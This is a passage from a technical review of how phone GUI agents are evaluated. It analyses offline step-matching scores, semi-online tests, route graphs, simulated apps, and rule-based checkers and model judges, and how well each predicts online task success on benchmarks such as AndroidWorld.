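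In the five-step example, changing the action probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to 70%, 0% and 30% gives a KL divergence of 0.44, so a limit of 0.03 would rule out the change. That limit would still let the probability of a wrong action rise from 10% to about 18%, which would reduce the chance of five valid steps from 59% to 37%. It would also stop the agent from switching abruptly to a better action, because KL divergence doesn't depend on which actions are valid.

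Yang and colleagues add a second measure aimed at the ambiguous zeros in the reward. GRPO gives every mismatched action in a group the same negative advantage. They multiply these negative advantages, and only these, by

$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa\,\hat{p},\ 1),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the group that matched the demonstration. The reasoning is that a mismatch is more likely to be a real error when the model already favours the demonstrated action. Their 4-billion-parameter model uses $\lambda_0 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1.5$. If one of eight sampled actions matches, $\lambda$ is 0.69 and the other seven receive about two thirds of the usual penalty. If three match, as on the calendar screen where two agents' taps on the day would also have worked, $\lambda$ reaches 1 and the valid alternatives receive the full penalty. With the scaling, the model completed 49 of 115 AndroidWorld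 tasks instead of 45, a difference that chance could easily produce. The setting needs tuning for each model, and for the 7-billion-parameter model Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of $\kappa$.

### The single-step case

The theory also explains why the same kind of training causes less trouble elsewhere. If a task has one step and one valid answer, then $H$ is 1, $\bar{\eta}$ is 0 and the bound becomes

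$$J(\pi) \geq 1 - C(\pi)\,(1 - M(\pi)).$$

When a task has one step and one correct answer, errors cannot accumulate, and any mismatch with the recorded answer is an error. If the test questions also come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, the offline score equals the success rate. Many mathematics problems with a single final answer meet these conditions, which may be why developers of reasoning models can often drop the KL penalty.

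Grounding, the task of locating an element on the screen, comes close to this case. The model receives a description of a button and must return a point inside it. Yang and colleagues trained two models on 40,000 grounding examples and tracked their scores on the benchmarks ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro. ScreenSpot-Pro differs more from the training data because its screenshots are much larger, up to 5120 by 2880 pixels. Both scores rose and levelled off after about 200 training steps, without the marked declines seen in multi-step navigation. The two scores were very strongly correlated across checkpoints, and the correlation was highest, at about 0.98, without a KL penalty.

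The result agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it. Both benchmarks test the same skill offline, so one would expect their scores to rise together. Grounding also differs from navigation in both the number of steps and the number of valid answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

### Yang and colleagues' test on checkpoints

The more direct test uses multi-step tasks. Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each with and without a KL penalty from the same starting point. They tested every intermediate checkpoint offline on AndroidControl with high-level instructions and online on AndroidWorld. They chose these benchmarks because both use phone tasks and the same action space.

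| Checkpoints | Pearson's correlation | p-value | Spearman's correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | – | – | – |
| With KL penalty | 0.89 | below 0.0001 | 0.83 | 0.0002 |
| Without KL penalty | 0.63 | 0.015 | 0.53 | 0.053 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two scores were unrelated. Both correlations are strong with the penalty and moderate without it, and the p-value for the rank correlation without the penalty is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. This is the best evidence for the view, because Yang and colleagues used one protocol throughout, compared checkpoints, which are what developers have to choose between, and changed the key factor in their theory.

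The figures are still somewhat uncertain. The p-values correspond to only about 14 checkpoints per group, and successive checkpoints of one run are too similar to count as independent observations. Each group also pools two model sizes. If the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints score higher than the smaller ones on both tests, the pooled correlation will be high even if the offline score is a poor predictor of which checkpoint of a given run is better.

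The test also doesn't show why the penalty helped. Yang and colleagues did not measure $C$ or $\bar{\eta}$, the two quantities in the theorem. In the runs without a penalty, performance on both tests fell while training reward rose, and the action probabilities became concentrated on fewer choices. The penalty may have improved the correlation mainly by preventing that collapse, and only slightly through $C$ and $\bar{\eta}$.

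### How much the theorem guarantees

Yang and colleagues interpret the roughly linear relation between the two scores as support for the theorem. However, the theorem gives only a minimum success rate, so a model with a lower guarantee can outperform one with a higher guarantee. A linear relation would follow only if the agents' success rates stayed close to the minimum and the agents differed little in $C$ and $\bar{\eta}$.

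Real agents are nowhere near the minimum. GUI-Libra-8B scores 64.3% on AndroidControl-v2 when it has only the high-level instruction and 88.9% when it also learns which step to carry out. Suppose, generously, that its own choice was valid in the whole of that difference. Then $\bar{\eta}$ is 24.6% and its invalid actions make up 11.1%. With AndroidWorld's limit of 20 steps and no occupancy mismatch at all, the bound is

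$$1 - 20 \times 0.111 = -1.22.$$

The model completed 42.6% of the tasks. The theorem would guarantee that rate only if fewer than 3% of the model's actions were invalid.

The slope of the observed line does not match the theorem either, so the theorem does not explain that line. For a limit of 20 steps, the theorem's guarantee rises by at least 20 points for every point of offline score. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the offline score rose from 36.4% for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model to 55.8% for the finished agent, and the online success rate rose from 3.5% to 25.2%, which is about 1.1 points online for each point offline.

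#### The demonstrator's own mismatch

Even the bound of −1.22 is too favourable, because $C$ cannot be 1 under the definition that Yang and colleagues use. The recorded distribution pools the states from all steps, so in recordings of $H$ steps each, opening states, in which the history is still empty, make up $1/H$ of the data. An agent at step one is always in an opening state, so the ratio must be $H$ or more for at least one such state. This applies to every agent, including a perfect copy of the person who made the recordings, whose mismatch is exactly $H$.

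The best possible guarantee is thus $1 - H^2(1 - M - \bar{\eta})$. In the five-step example, the guarantee for the agent that acts validly 90% of the time is −1.5 instead of 0.50. For a 20-step task, the guarantee is positive only if fewer than one action in 400 is invalid.

This defect is easy to repair. The proof adds up the errors of all steps, so it needs only the agent's visits averaged over the steps, not the worst single step. Let $\bar{C}(\pi)$ be the largest ratio of the agent's average visits to the recorded share:

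$$\bar{C}(\pi) = \sup_{s:\, d_\mu(s)>0}\ \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} d_{\pi,t}(s)}{d_\mu(s)}.$$

The theorem holds with $\bar{C}$ in place of $C$, and $\bar{C}$ is 1 for the demonstrator. With this change, the values in the earlier table make sense again, but the guarantee for GUI-Libra-8B returns to −1.22, which is still useless.

#### States that nobody recorded

The condition that every visited state must occur in the recordings is harder to fix. In the comparison of AndroidControl with AndroidWorld, it fails from the first step, because a state includes the instruction and AndroidWorld's tasks are different. Read strictly, the theorem does not apply to the experiment that Yang and colleagues offer in support of it.

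The condition also conflicts with the idea of valid alternatives. In the calendar task, the person tapped the plus button. An agent that taps the day instead may see the same form next, but its history now contains a tap that the recording lacks, so it is in an unrecorded state. Taken literally, the condition allows a valid alternative only at the last step. Yang and colleagues also allow a "belief state" in place of the full history, and on that looser reading both routes could count as equivalent once they reach the same form. Even then, the condition excludes an agent that opens a settings page no annotator visited.

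One can drop the condition at a price. If $u_t$ is the probability that the agent is in an unrecorded state at step $t$, and one assumes the worst about its actions there, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \geq 1 - H\,C(\pi)\,(1 - M(\pi) - \bar{\eta}_\pi) - \sum_{t=1}^{H} u_t.$$

No offline test can measure the new term, which is probably large for agents that fail. *How GUI Agents Fail* analysed 3,718 attempts by eleven models and found that failure was closely associated with long stretches off the expected path and with repeated actions that made no progress. Recordings of people completing tasks successfully are least likely to contain these situations.

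#### Recovery and the step limit

The union bound treats every invalid action as ending the attempt, so agents that recover from mistakes do better than the theorem guarantees. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) measures recovery on recorded tasks by leaving the screen unchanged after a wrong action and giving the agent twice the recorded number of steps. It reports error-free successes separately from those that include recoveries. Yang and colleagues' theorem has no term for recovery, though they warn that an agent that concentrates on the demonstrator's choices may lose the variety of behaviour that recovery needs.

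The assumption that failure requires an invalid action can also be false. Suppose an agent scrolls through a long contact list, whereas the person in the demonstration used the search field. Each scroll brings the agent closer to the contact, but it uses up its 20 steps before getting there. If the scrolling were called invalid because it wastes steps, whether an action is valid would depend on how many steps are left, which people judging a single screenshot would not know.

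#### The limits on drift

The two KL bounds are weaker still. Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning set has 40,000 steps. In a dataset of that size, many states occur only once, so $\rho$ is at most 1/40,000. With 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a very tight limit, the first bound allows the occupancy mismatch to grow by almost 36,000. The mismatch can never exceed $1/\rho$, or 40,000, and the bound is above that maximum for any $\varepsilon$ greater than 0.00125.

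The second bound depends on the reference model nearly always taking the demonstrated action. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model matched only 44.5% of the steps on AndroidControl-v2, so $\bar{\delta}$ is at least 55.5% if the test is representative. After training, it matched 55.8%, so at most 44.2% of its actions can be valid but uncredited. This limit comes from subtraction alone and is tighter than the KL bound.

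Training does not enforce the assumption behind these bounds either. The penalty in GRPO has a small weight and is averaged over the training screens, whereas the bounds require a strict limit in every state, including states the agent meets only online.

### What survives as a qualitative account

A better result is available from the same mathematics. The theorem requires $\bar{\eta}$ to be stable across the policies under comparison, not small. Pinsker's inequality applies to any set of actions, including the set of valid actions other than the demonstrated one. It follows that

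$$|\bar{\eta}_\pi - \bar{\eta}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}| \leq \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

If two checkpoints are both within a given distance of the same reference model, their values of $\bar{\eta}$ differ by at most twice that distance. If one checkpoint's offline score is higher by more than this margin, that checkpoint also takes more valid actions in the recorded states. This argument does not depend on the rarest state or require the reference model to copy the demonstrator.

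The margin is wide, at 24 points when $\varepsilon = 0.03$. A two-point lead in the offline score would exceed it only if $\varepsilon$ were below 0.0002. These figures assume the worst case, in which training shifts as much probability as the limit allows into or out of the uncredited valid actions. Typical changes are probably much smaller. The inequality still gives good reason to expect better predictions when checkpoints stay near a common starting point, which is consistent with the correlations of 0.89 and 0.63.

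The argument applies to checkpoints of one run and barely to agents from different developers. Those agents have no common reference model, and the share of their valid actions that goes uncredited need not be similar. UI-S1-7B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B, for example, have almost equal offline scores but very different online success. Such differences therefore don't contradict the view, but the view doesn't help predict them either.

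Another of Yang and colleagues' comparisons suggests that staying close to the demonstrations is not enough by itself to make offline scores reliable. They fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model in three ways, always to imitate recorded steps and without reinforcement learning. One version learned from examples with written reasoning, another also saw the same examples without the reasoning, and the third was trained with more weight on the action than on the reasoning.

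| Supervised fine-tuning | Offline score, AndroidControl-v2, high-level (%) | AndroidWorld tasks completed (of 115) |
|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 45.7 | 6 |
| With and without reasoning | 45.5 | 13 |
| With and without reasoning, more weight on actions | 44.5 | 15 |

The offline score fell slightly while the number of completed tasks more than doubled. The task counts are small, so chance may explain part of the increase. But all three models were trained to imitate the same data, and a developer who relied on this offline score would have chosen the one that completed the fewest tasks.

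The account would be more useful if developers measured its quantities. They can measure off-demonstration validity by having people look at recorded screens and judge whether a mismatched action would have worked. For an agent with an offline score of 64%, a random sample of 200 mismatches would estimate $\bar{\eta}$ to within about two and a half points. Occupancy mismatch is harder to measure, because finding out which screens an agent reaches by itself requires running it.

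## The view that offline tests should let the agent continue from its own history

An offline test differs from real use in both its screens and the history it gives the agent. The history in the test is flawless because it comes from the demonstrator, while an agent working by itself has only the record of what it did. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap between offline and online results to this difference and to training that rewards each step without regard to later ones. They keep the recordings but let the agent continue from its own outputs in both testing and training.

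### Two histories

Before step $t$, an ordinary offline test gives the agent the history

$$H_t^{\text{static}} = \{(S_1^*, a_1^*), \ldots, (S_{t-1}^*, a_{t-1}^*)\},$$

whereas an agent in use has

$$H_t^{\text{online}} = \{(S_1, a_1^{\pi}, \mathcal{T}_1^{\pi}), \ldots, (S_{t-1}, a_{t-1}^{\pi}, \mathcal{T}_{t-1}^{\pi})\}.$$

Here $S$ is a screen, $a$ is an action, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the reasoning the agent wrote before acting. An asterisk marks what comes from the recording, and $\pi$ marks what the agent produced.

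Suppose a person switched a phone to dark mode in five steps: open Settings, tap "Display", tap "Dark theme", flip the switch on the page that opens, and signal completion. Before the third step, the static history holds two correct actions. An agent on a real phone might have opened Settings, tapped "Accessibility", gone back and then tapped "Display". Its history would include the detour, the screens it saw and its own notes about them.

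### Semi-Online Performance on a five-step task

Semi-Online Performance (SOP) is Lu and colleagues' test on the AndroidControl recordings. For the dark-mode task it could run as follows.

1. The agent receives the instruction, the first recorded screen and an empty history. It writes its reasoning and opens Settings, which matches the demonstration.
2. The test shows the second recorded screen. The history now contains the agent's own reasoning and action. The agent taps "Display", which also matches.
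3. The third recorded screen lists the display options. The agent taps a small switch beside the words "Dark theme", whereas the person tapped the words. This is a mismatch, so the test ends.

The agent has completed two of the five steps. An ordinary offline test would have continued to steps four and five using the demonstrator's history, and if the agent had matched the demonstrator's actions on both, it would have scored 80%.

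SOP has three measures. For $N$ tasks, let $t_i$ be the number of recorded steps in task $i$ and $s_i$ the number that the agent matches before its first mismatch. Then

$$\text{Progress} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{t_i}, \qquad \text{Task Success Rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s_i = t_i\},$$

and the SOP score is the average of the two. If the agent matches every step of a second task, its Progress over both tasks is 70%, its Task Success Rate 50% and its SOP score 60%.

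The agent's "own history" in this test contains fewer mistakes than the one it would have in use. The agent reaches the next step only if its action matches the demonstrator's, so the actions in its history differ from the demonstration only slightly, in tap position or wording. SOP therefore never tests whether an agent notices a wrong tap and corrects it. The main addition to the history is the agent's reasoning. If the agent misread an amount on a receipt and wrote the wrong figure in its notes, it has to continue with those notes.

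SOP also differs from the ordinary test by stopping at the first mismatch, which lowers the result even if the history makes no difference. If an agent matches each step with probability $p$, independently of the others, its expected Progress on tasks of $n$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k.$$

The next table compares this expectation for five-step tasks with the Progress that Lu and colleagues report. They trained the third and fourth agents from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the two differ only in the kind of reinforcement learning used.

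| Agent | Ordinary offline score (%) | Expected Progress (%) | Reported Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.7 | 21 | 16.8 |
| The same after SFT | 56.1 | 24 | 17.0 |
| The same after offline reinforcement learning | 59.0 | 27 | 18.3 |
| The same after semi-online reinforcement learning | 66.8 | 35 | 30.6 |
| UI-S1-7B (SFT, then semi-online) | 68.2 | 37 | 32.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 72.5 | 42 | 28.1 |
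| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2 | 38 | 17.1 |

Every agent falls short of the expectation, but the two trained on their own history reach almost 90% of it. The agents trained with SFT or offline reinforcement learning reach about 70%, and AgentCPM-GUI-8B reaches less than half. This fits the view that an agent's own notes confuse it unless it has trained with them.

The calculation is rough, since real tasks vary in length and errors cluster in hard tasks. First steps are also harder than later ones. *Don't Act Blindly* reports first-step accuracy five to eight points below the average for all steps in six models. A seven-point deficit would reduce expected Progress by about a tenth, which is nearly the whole shortfall of the two semi-online agents but less than half of the shortfall after SFT or offline reinforcement learning. Prompt differences between the two tests may also contribute to the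 shortfalls of UI-TARS-7B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B. A test that stopped at the first mismatch but kept the demonstrator's history would isolate the effect of the agent's notes.

### Training on the agent's own history

Semi-online reinforcement learning uses the same idea and has the current model attempt each recorded task several times. If every attempt ended at the first mismatch, the model would get no practice on later steps, so Lu and colleagues add a patch. After a mismatch, the patch replaces the model's action in the history with the demonstrator's and continues from the next recorded screen. Once an attempt has used a preset number of patches, the next mismatch ends it.

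In the dark-mode task, the patch would replace the tap on the small switch with a tap on "Dark theme", and the agent would continue on the page with the larger switch. The inserted action can come without reasoning, with reasoning from another model, or with reasoning that the current model writes after receiving the correct action as a hint. Because the patch removes the mistaken action, the agent still doesn't practise recovering from its own errors.

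The reward for one step is 0.1 for a readable format, another 0.4 for the right type of action and another 0.5 for an exact match. A tap in the wrong place therefore earns 0.5. Lu and colleagues then add discounted rewards from later steps:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

With $\gamma$ set to 0.5, each reward counts half as much as the one before it. If all five steps match, the first action has a return of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 1.94$. If the first two match and the third is a tap in the wrong place, which gets a reward of 0.5, the return is $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 1.63$, because the preferred version of the method stops the sum at the first mismatch. An early action therefore has a higher return if the agent's later steps go well. Continuing the sum through the patched steps changed the online results by only about one AndroidWorld task.

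Two advantages turn these returns into a training signal. The step-level advantage $A^S$ compares an action's return with the returns of the other attempts at the same step. The episode-level advantage $A^E$ compares the total return of the whole attempt with the totals of the other attempts. Both are measured in standard deviations, and Lu and colleagues add them:

$$A(a_t) = A^E + \omega A^S(a_t), \qquad \omega = 1.$$

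If an attempt is one standard deviation better than average overall, but its fourth action is half a standard deviation worse than the others at that step, that action has an advantage of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Training still makes the action more likely, but it raises the probability of better actions in the same attempt by more. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) builds on semi-online training but argues that rewards for whole attempts are too sparse for long tasks, and it assigns credit more finely to single steps.

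Semi-online reinforcement learning alone raised the AndroidWorld success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 14.9% to 30.4%, or from about 17 to 35 of the 116 tasks. Offline reinforcement learning on the same data reached only 15.7%. UI-S1-7B, which was trained with SFT before semi-online reinforcement learning, reached 34.0%. The semi-online agent without SFT also beat the starting model on the other three online tests, by 20 points on AITW-Gen, 7.5 on AITW-Web and 3.6 on MiniWob++. When Lu and colleagues repeated the training with other sizes of the model, AndroidWorld success rose from 5.0% to 13.1% with 3 billion parameters and from 28.3% to 38.9% with 32 billion.

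It is less clear how much of this comes from the agent's own history, because the method also changes how training assigns credit. In runs without patches, removing the later rewards by setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered Progress from 27.9% to 22.2% and the Task Success Rate from 15.4% to 11.2%. Both runs used the agent's own history, so a good part of the improvement in SOP depends on the discounted rewards. The online gains are stronger evidence for the training method as a whole than for any one part of it, and they don't by themselves show that SOP is a good predictor.

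### How closely SOP follows AndroidWorld

Lu and colleagues report an R squared of 0.934 between SOP and AndroidWorld success, compared with 0.470 for ordinary offline scores on AndroidControl with high-level instructions and 0.398 for those on GUI Odyssey. They do not state in the text how many or which models these fits include. Their main results give both SOP and AndroidWorld scores for ten models, one of them with two prompts.

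| Agent | Progress (%) | Task Success Rate (%) | SOP score (%) | AndroidWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-7B | 7.6 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 17.4 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Lu and colleagues' prompt | 16.8 | 9.1 | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| The same after SFT | 17.0 | 9.3 | 13.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, other prompt | 17.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 22.0 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 17.1 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 16.4 |
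| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 17.8 | 10.2 | 14.0 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after offline reinforcement learning | 18.3 | 10.5 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 28.1 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after semi-online reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 16.0 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
| UI-S1-7B | 32.4 | 16.3 | 24.4 | 34.0 |

The best evidence for SOP comes from AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-S1-7B. The ordinary offline score does not distinguish them, but UI-S1-7B scores far higher on both SOP and AndroidWorld. The three agents with SOP scores above 20 all complete at least 30% of the tasks online.

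SOP is a poor guide to online success in the middle of the table, where six rows have SOP scores between 13.0 and 14.4 but online success rates from 14.9% to 31.5%. Offline reinforcement learning also scores slightly higher than SFT on SOP, although the SFT agent completes about seven more AndroidWorld tasks. A straight line through all eleven rows has an R squared of about 0.57, so the published 0.934 must come from a different selection of results.

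The experiments with patches allow a closer comparison because the agents differ only in how Lu and colleagues trained them. These runs used 1,000 training samples.

| Patches during training | SOP score (%) | AndroidWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 30.0 |
| At most one, without reasoning | 24.4 | 34.0 |
| Unlimited, without reasoning | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| Unlimited, with the current model's reasoning | 26.1 | 32.8 |
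| Unlimited, with another model's reasoning | 22.6 | 24.0 |

A developer who chose the agent with the highest SOP score would have got one within two points of the best online result, which is good enough for most purposes. But the last method's SOP score is slightly higher than without patches, even though its AndroidWorld success is six points lower. SOP averages two measures, and only one of them fell along with online success. The Task Success Rate dropped from 15.0% to 13.3%, while Progress rose from 29.6% to 31.8%.

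The online figures need the same caution as in earlier comparisons. *Don't Act Blindly* lists UI-S1-7B at 22.7% on AndroidWorld, 11 percentage points below the figure Lu and colleagues report. An error of that size in the score of one of the top three agents would noticeably weaken any fit to so few agents.

### Valid alternatives under SOP

The tap on the small switch in the dark-mode example would have worked on many phones, but SOP counts it as a failure and, unlike the ordinary test, gives the agent no credit for any later step. An agent that always acts validly but chooses the demonstrated action only 70% of the time would score 70% on the ordinary offline test. On five-step tasks, its expected Progress would be 39% and its Task Success Rate 17%, although it would complete every task online. A second agent that also always acts validly but chooses the demonstrated action 80% of the time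 would have a Task Success Rate of 33%, almost twice as high, although the two agents are equally capable.

Using the agent's own history therefore doesn't help with partial verifiability. It doesn't help with unrecorded screens either, because SOP stops where an agent would start to see them. Other researchers have changed the offline test to address parts of both problems.

### Leaving the screen unchanged after a mismatch

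The simulation in *Don't Act Blindly* lets the agent try again on the same screen after a mismatch, up to a total of twice the recorded number of steps. The agent's history can therefore contain its own failed actions, which neither SOP nor the patched training allows.

The justification is that many failed actions on real phones have no visible effect, for instance when a tap misses its button or a page does not load. *Don't Act Blindly* cites a count of 1,265 task attempts, where time-outs from repeated ineffective actions made up 72.3% of the failures. But that figure measures how failed attempts ended, not what a typical wrong action does, and a wrong tap on a working button usually opens something.

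*Don't Act Blindly* uses the simulation to test VeriGUI, a pair of agents that predict what each action will change on the screen and then compare the next screenshot with the prediction. Six models have results both in the simulation and on AndroidWorld.

| Model | Simulation, no errors (%) | Simulation, recovery allowed (%) | AndroidWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |
| UI-R1-3B | 0 | 0 | 10.9 |
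| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.2 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| VeriGUI-3B | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.6 |
| UI-S1-7B | 13.3 | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| VeriGUI-7B | 16.7 | 23.5 | 25.1 |

The simulation identifies the two weakest models and the strongest one. However, it places VeriGUI-3B level with UI-S1-7B, even though VeriGUI-3B completes little more than half as many tasks online. The simulation may favour VeriGUI-3B because the model's training data also include failures in which the screen doesn't change after an action.

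Allowing recovery adds only three to seven points for the four models that complete any tasks, far less than independent retries would add. UI-S1-7B matches 44.5% of steps in this study's ordinary offline test. If each attempt at a step succeeded independently with that probability, the agent would finish a five-step task within ten steps about half the time, but it finishes 16.7% of the tasks. Agents evidently tend to repeat a mistake when they see the same screen again.

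A separate test in *Don't Act Blindly* measures this tendency. The agent is given an unchanged screen and a history that includes a failed action, and the test records whether it repeats that action or produces the demonstrated one. UI-S1-7B repeated the failed action in 20.5% of cases and produced the demonstrated action in 43.6%. For OS-Atlas-7B, the figures were 43.3% and 10.7%. The failed actions came from GPT-4o, so they may differ from the tested agents' own mistakes.

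When an agent takes a valid action other than the recorded one, it loses less credit in the simulation than under SOP, but it gets false feedback. An agent that taps the small switch sees the phone stay in light mode, as if the tap had failed. It can then tap the words "Dark theme" and continue, after one wasted step. The simulation also never shows a new screen after a mistake. *Don't Act Blindly* acknowledges that the simulation leaves out unintended navigation, partly loaded pages and crashes.

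### Recording more than one route

Recording valid alternatives is a more direct way to credit them. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, has people carry out each offline task in several ways. It merges the recordings into a graph in which each node is a screen and each arrow is an action that leads to another screen. If two people reach the same screen by different routes, their routes meet at one node. The agent succeeds if its actions lead to the final node and it declares the task finished. In the dark-mode task, the graph could include both the small switch and the page with the larger one, provided someone had used each.

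*ColorBench* (2025) uses a graph of connected screens for long tasks with several parts. An agent can go back after a wrong turn, and milestones measure how much of the task it has completed. The graph covers some mistakes as well as valid alternatives, because the agent sees where a recorded wrong turn leads.

*SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a much larger graph. An automated program had explored 49 popular apps and stored about three million screens, with some 20 million actions between them. Xu and colleagues wrote instructions to fit routes through this graph, mostly with the help of language models. They test agents in two ways. In the first, the agent is tested along a single recorded path and given the correct earlier actions. In the second, it moves freely through the graph, and its history comes from its own choices.

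The two methods can rank the same agents in a different order. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the agent framework AppAgent-v1 completed 18.5% of the simple tasks on a single path, and MobileAgent-v2 completed 13.5%. With free movement, AppAgent-v1 completed 19.8% and MobileAgent-v2 completed 25.5%. Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the history. The single-path test supplies correct earlier actions, but an agent that depends on its own choices can get stuck on a wrong route. MobileAgent-v2 has a reflection step that helps it recover. This result, from a different test, agrees with Lu and colleagues' argument. However, free movement also credits more routes, so the history may not be the only cause.

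Accepting more routes doesn't always make the test easier. On the simple tasks, letting agents move freely raised the success rate for nine of fifteen combinations of framework and model, lowered it for five and left one at zero. Agents get credit for alternative routes but are no longer given a correct history at each step. Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include online success rates, so it doesn't show which of the two methods predicts them better.

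Even a large graph can't include every action an agent might take. Xu and colleagues supply a fixed list of search terms for each instruction and treat any other search as invalid, since nobody recorded its results. The work of building the graph is another limit. *MobiBench* (2025) argues that it takes exhaustive annotation, and instead adds several accepted branches to a static dataset.

### Generating the missing screens

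A learned simulator, called a GUI world model, can in principle show an agent any screen. It predicts the next screen from the current one and the agent's action, and the agent then acts on the predicted screen. If the predictions were right, this would handle both valid alternatives and unrecorded mistakes. In the dark-mode task, the simulator would have to turn the screen dark after a tap on the small switch and keep every later page dark.

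*GUI-CC* (2026) tests whether world models are consistent enough for this use. One part feeds the predicted screens back into the model and checks whether a real sequence of actions can still be carried out and whether earlier changes persist. The other part runs fixed agents inside the simulated interface and measures whether they reach milestones, loop or stop making progress. Both parts matter because an agent can fail in a simulator due to the simulator's errors. For example, if the simulator omits the "Dark theme" button, the agent can't tap it as it could on a real phone.

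Code can replace the learned predictions. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) generates working imitations of apps, together with programs that check whether the agent has completed the task. The agent can therefore succeed by any route, and its wrong actions have real effects within the imitation. *GUI-GENESIS* trained agents on 969 instructions and evaluated them on 149 others, both in the generated apps and in the live WeChat mini-apps (small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat), where human annotators judged success. A developer would need paired results like these to check whether success in a simulated interface carries over to the real one. The imitation may still leave out what makes the real app difficult, such as a login page, a slow connection or an unexpected pop-up.

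## The view that only running the agent measures task success

A recorded or simulated interface contains only what somebody captured, predicted or programmed. Rawles and colleagues therefore regard running the agent and checking the outcome as the gold standard. They accept that scores on human demonstrations correlate with real-world performance. But they warn that matching single steps can mislead, partly because an agent can take a different route or recover from a mistake, and the environment can respond differently from one attempt to the next.

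In *MobileGUI-RL*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to training. They argue that agents trained on recordings overfit to particular interface patterns, while real interfaces keep changing. Suppose a coupon pop-up covers the "Order" button in a food delivery app. The agent has to close the pop-up first, but if the annotator never met it, no recorded step rewards closing it. Recordings include the delays and errors that annotators met (AndroidControl, for example, has a "wait" action), but an agent's own mistakes lead to different ones.

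### How a program checks the outcome

Every AndroidWorld task has its own code for preparing the phone, checking the outcome and cleaning up. If the task is to send a text message, an attempt goes as follows.

1. The test draws a phone number and a message at random, sets the phone's clock to 15 October 2023 at 15:34 UTC and brings the phone into its starting state.
2. The agent acts until it declares the task complete or runs out of steps.
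3. The checker opens the phone's message database through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool with access to files, settings and app data. The agent succeeds if the database holds the right text to the right number.
4. The clean-up code removes what the attempt left behind.

When an outcome leaves no such record, such as a timer that the agent has to set without starting, the checker reads the elements on the screen instead. Some two-part tasks, such as writing a note and texting its contents to someone, give half the credit for each part.

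This kind of checker tests only the conditions its programmer wrote down. If it checks only for the requested message, it will pass an agent that also texted a stranger. To make the test repeatable, Rawles and colleagues fixed the versions of Android and the apps, and chose apps that need no login and can store their data on the phone. These choices exclude login pages and much of the changing content of live services. AndroidWorld therefore tests whether agents can take alternative routes and recover from mistakes much better than it tests whether they can handle unexpected events that are missing from recordings.

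Checkers can also be wrong. In the *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2026) found bugs in the official evaluation code of AndroidLab, another online phone test, which has 138 tasks in nine apps. They had people verify the results of their own agents.

| Agent | Official checker (%) | Human verification (%) | Difference (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-2B | 36.2 | 44.2 | 11 |
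| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 55.1 | 68.1 | 18 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | 52.9 | 68.1 | 21 |

The official checker scores the 8-billion-parameter agent higher than the larger one, but the human reviewers judged that both completed the same number of tasks. Because the checker's error differs between agents, adding a constant to every score would not correct it. The corrected scores are also not comparable with the official scores of other developers' agents, which may be too low for the same reason.

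### How a model judges the outcome

Testers usually cannot read the database behind a live website, so they use a judge model to assess task success from the agent's observations and actions. Shi and colleagues give the judge the instruction and the last few screenshots of an attempt, and it outputs whether the agent completed the task. This works if those screenshots contain the necessary evidence. If the agent had to sort hotels by price before opening one, the last few screenshots may not show whether it did.

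*MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to score phone tasks that have no rule-based checks. The judge receives descriptions of the actions and every screenshot from the attempt, with taps and swipes marked and typed words added in red text. It analyses each step and then scores the attempt 1 or 0. The best version matched the verified labels on about 86% of 1,000 attempts.

Even a judge this accurate changes the scores. Suppose it accepts a share $a$ of real successes and a share $b$ of failures. An agent with a true success rate $s$ then receives the score

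$$m = a\,s + b\,(1-s).$$

If $a$ is 0.86 and $b$ is 0.14, an agent that completes 20% of its tasks scores 28%, and one that completes 80% scores 72%. The judge preserves their order but shrinks the difference from 60 points to 43. If $a$ and $b$ vary between agents, the order may change too.

The choice of judge can change a score more than chance does. Yang and colleagues' GUI-Libra-8B scores 19.3% on Online-Mind2Web with one judge and 36.7% with another. The difference is about 52 of the 300 tasks, while the standard error of each score is less than three percentage points. If both judges rated the same attempts, their error rates must add up to at least 17%.

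### Training in a running environment

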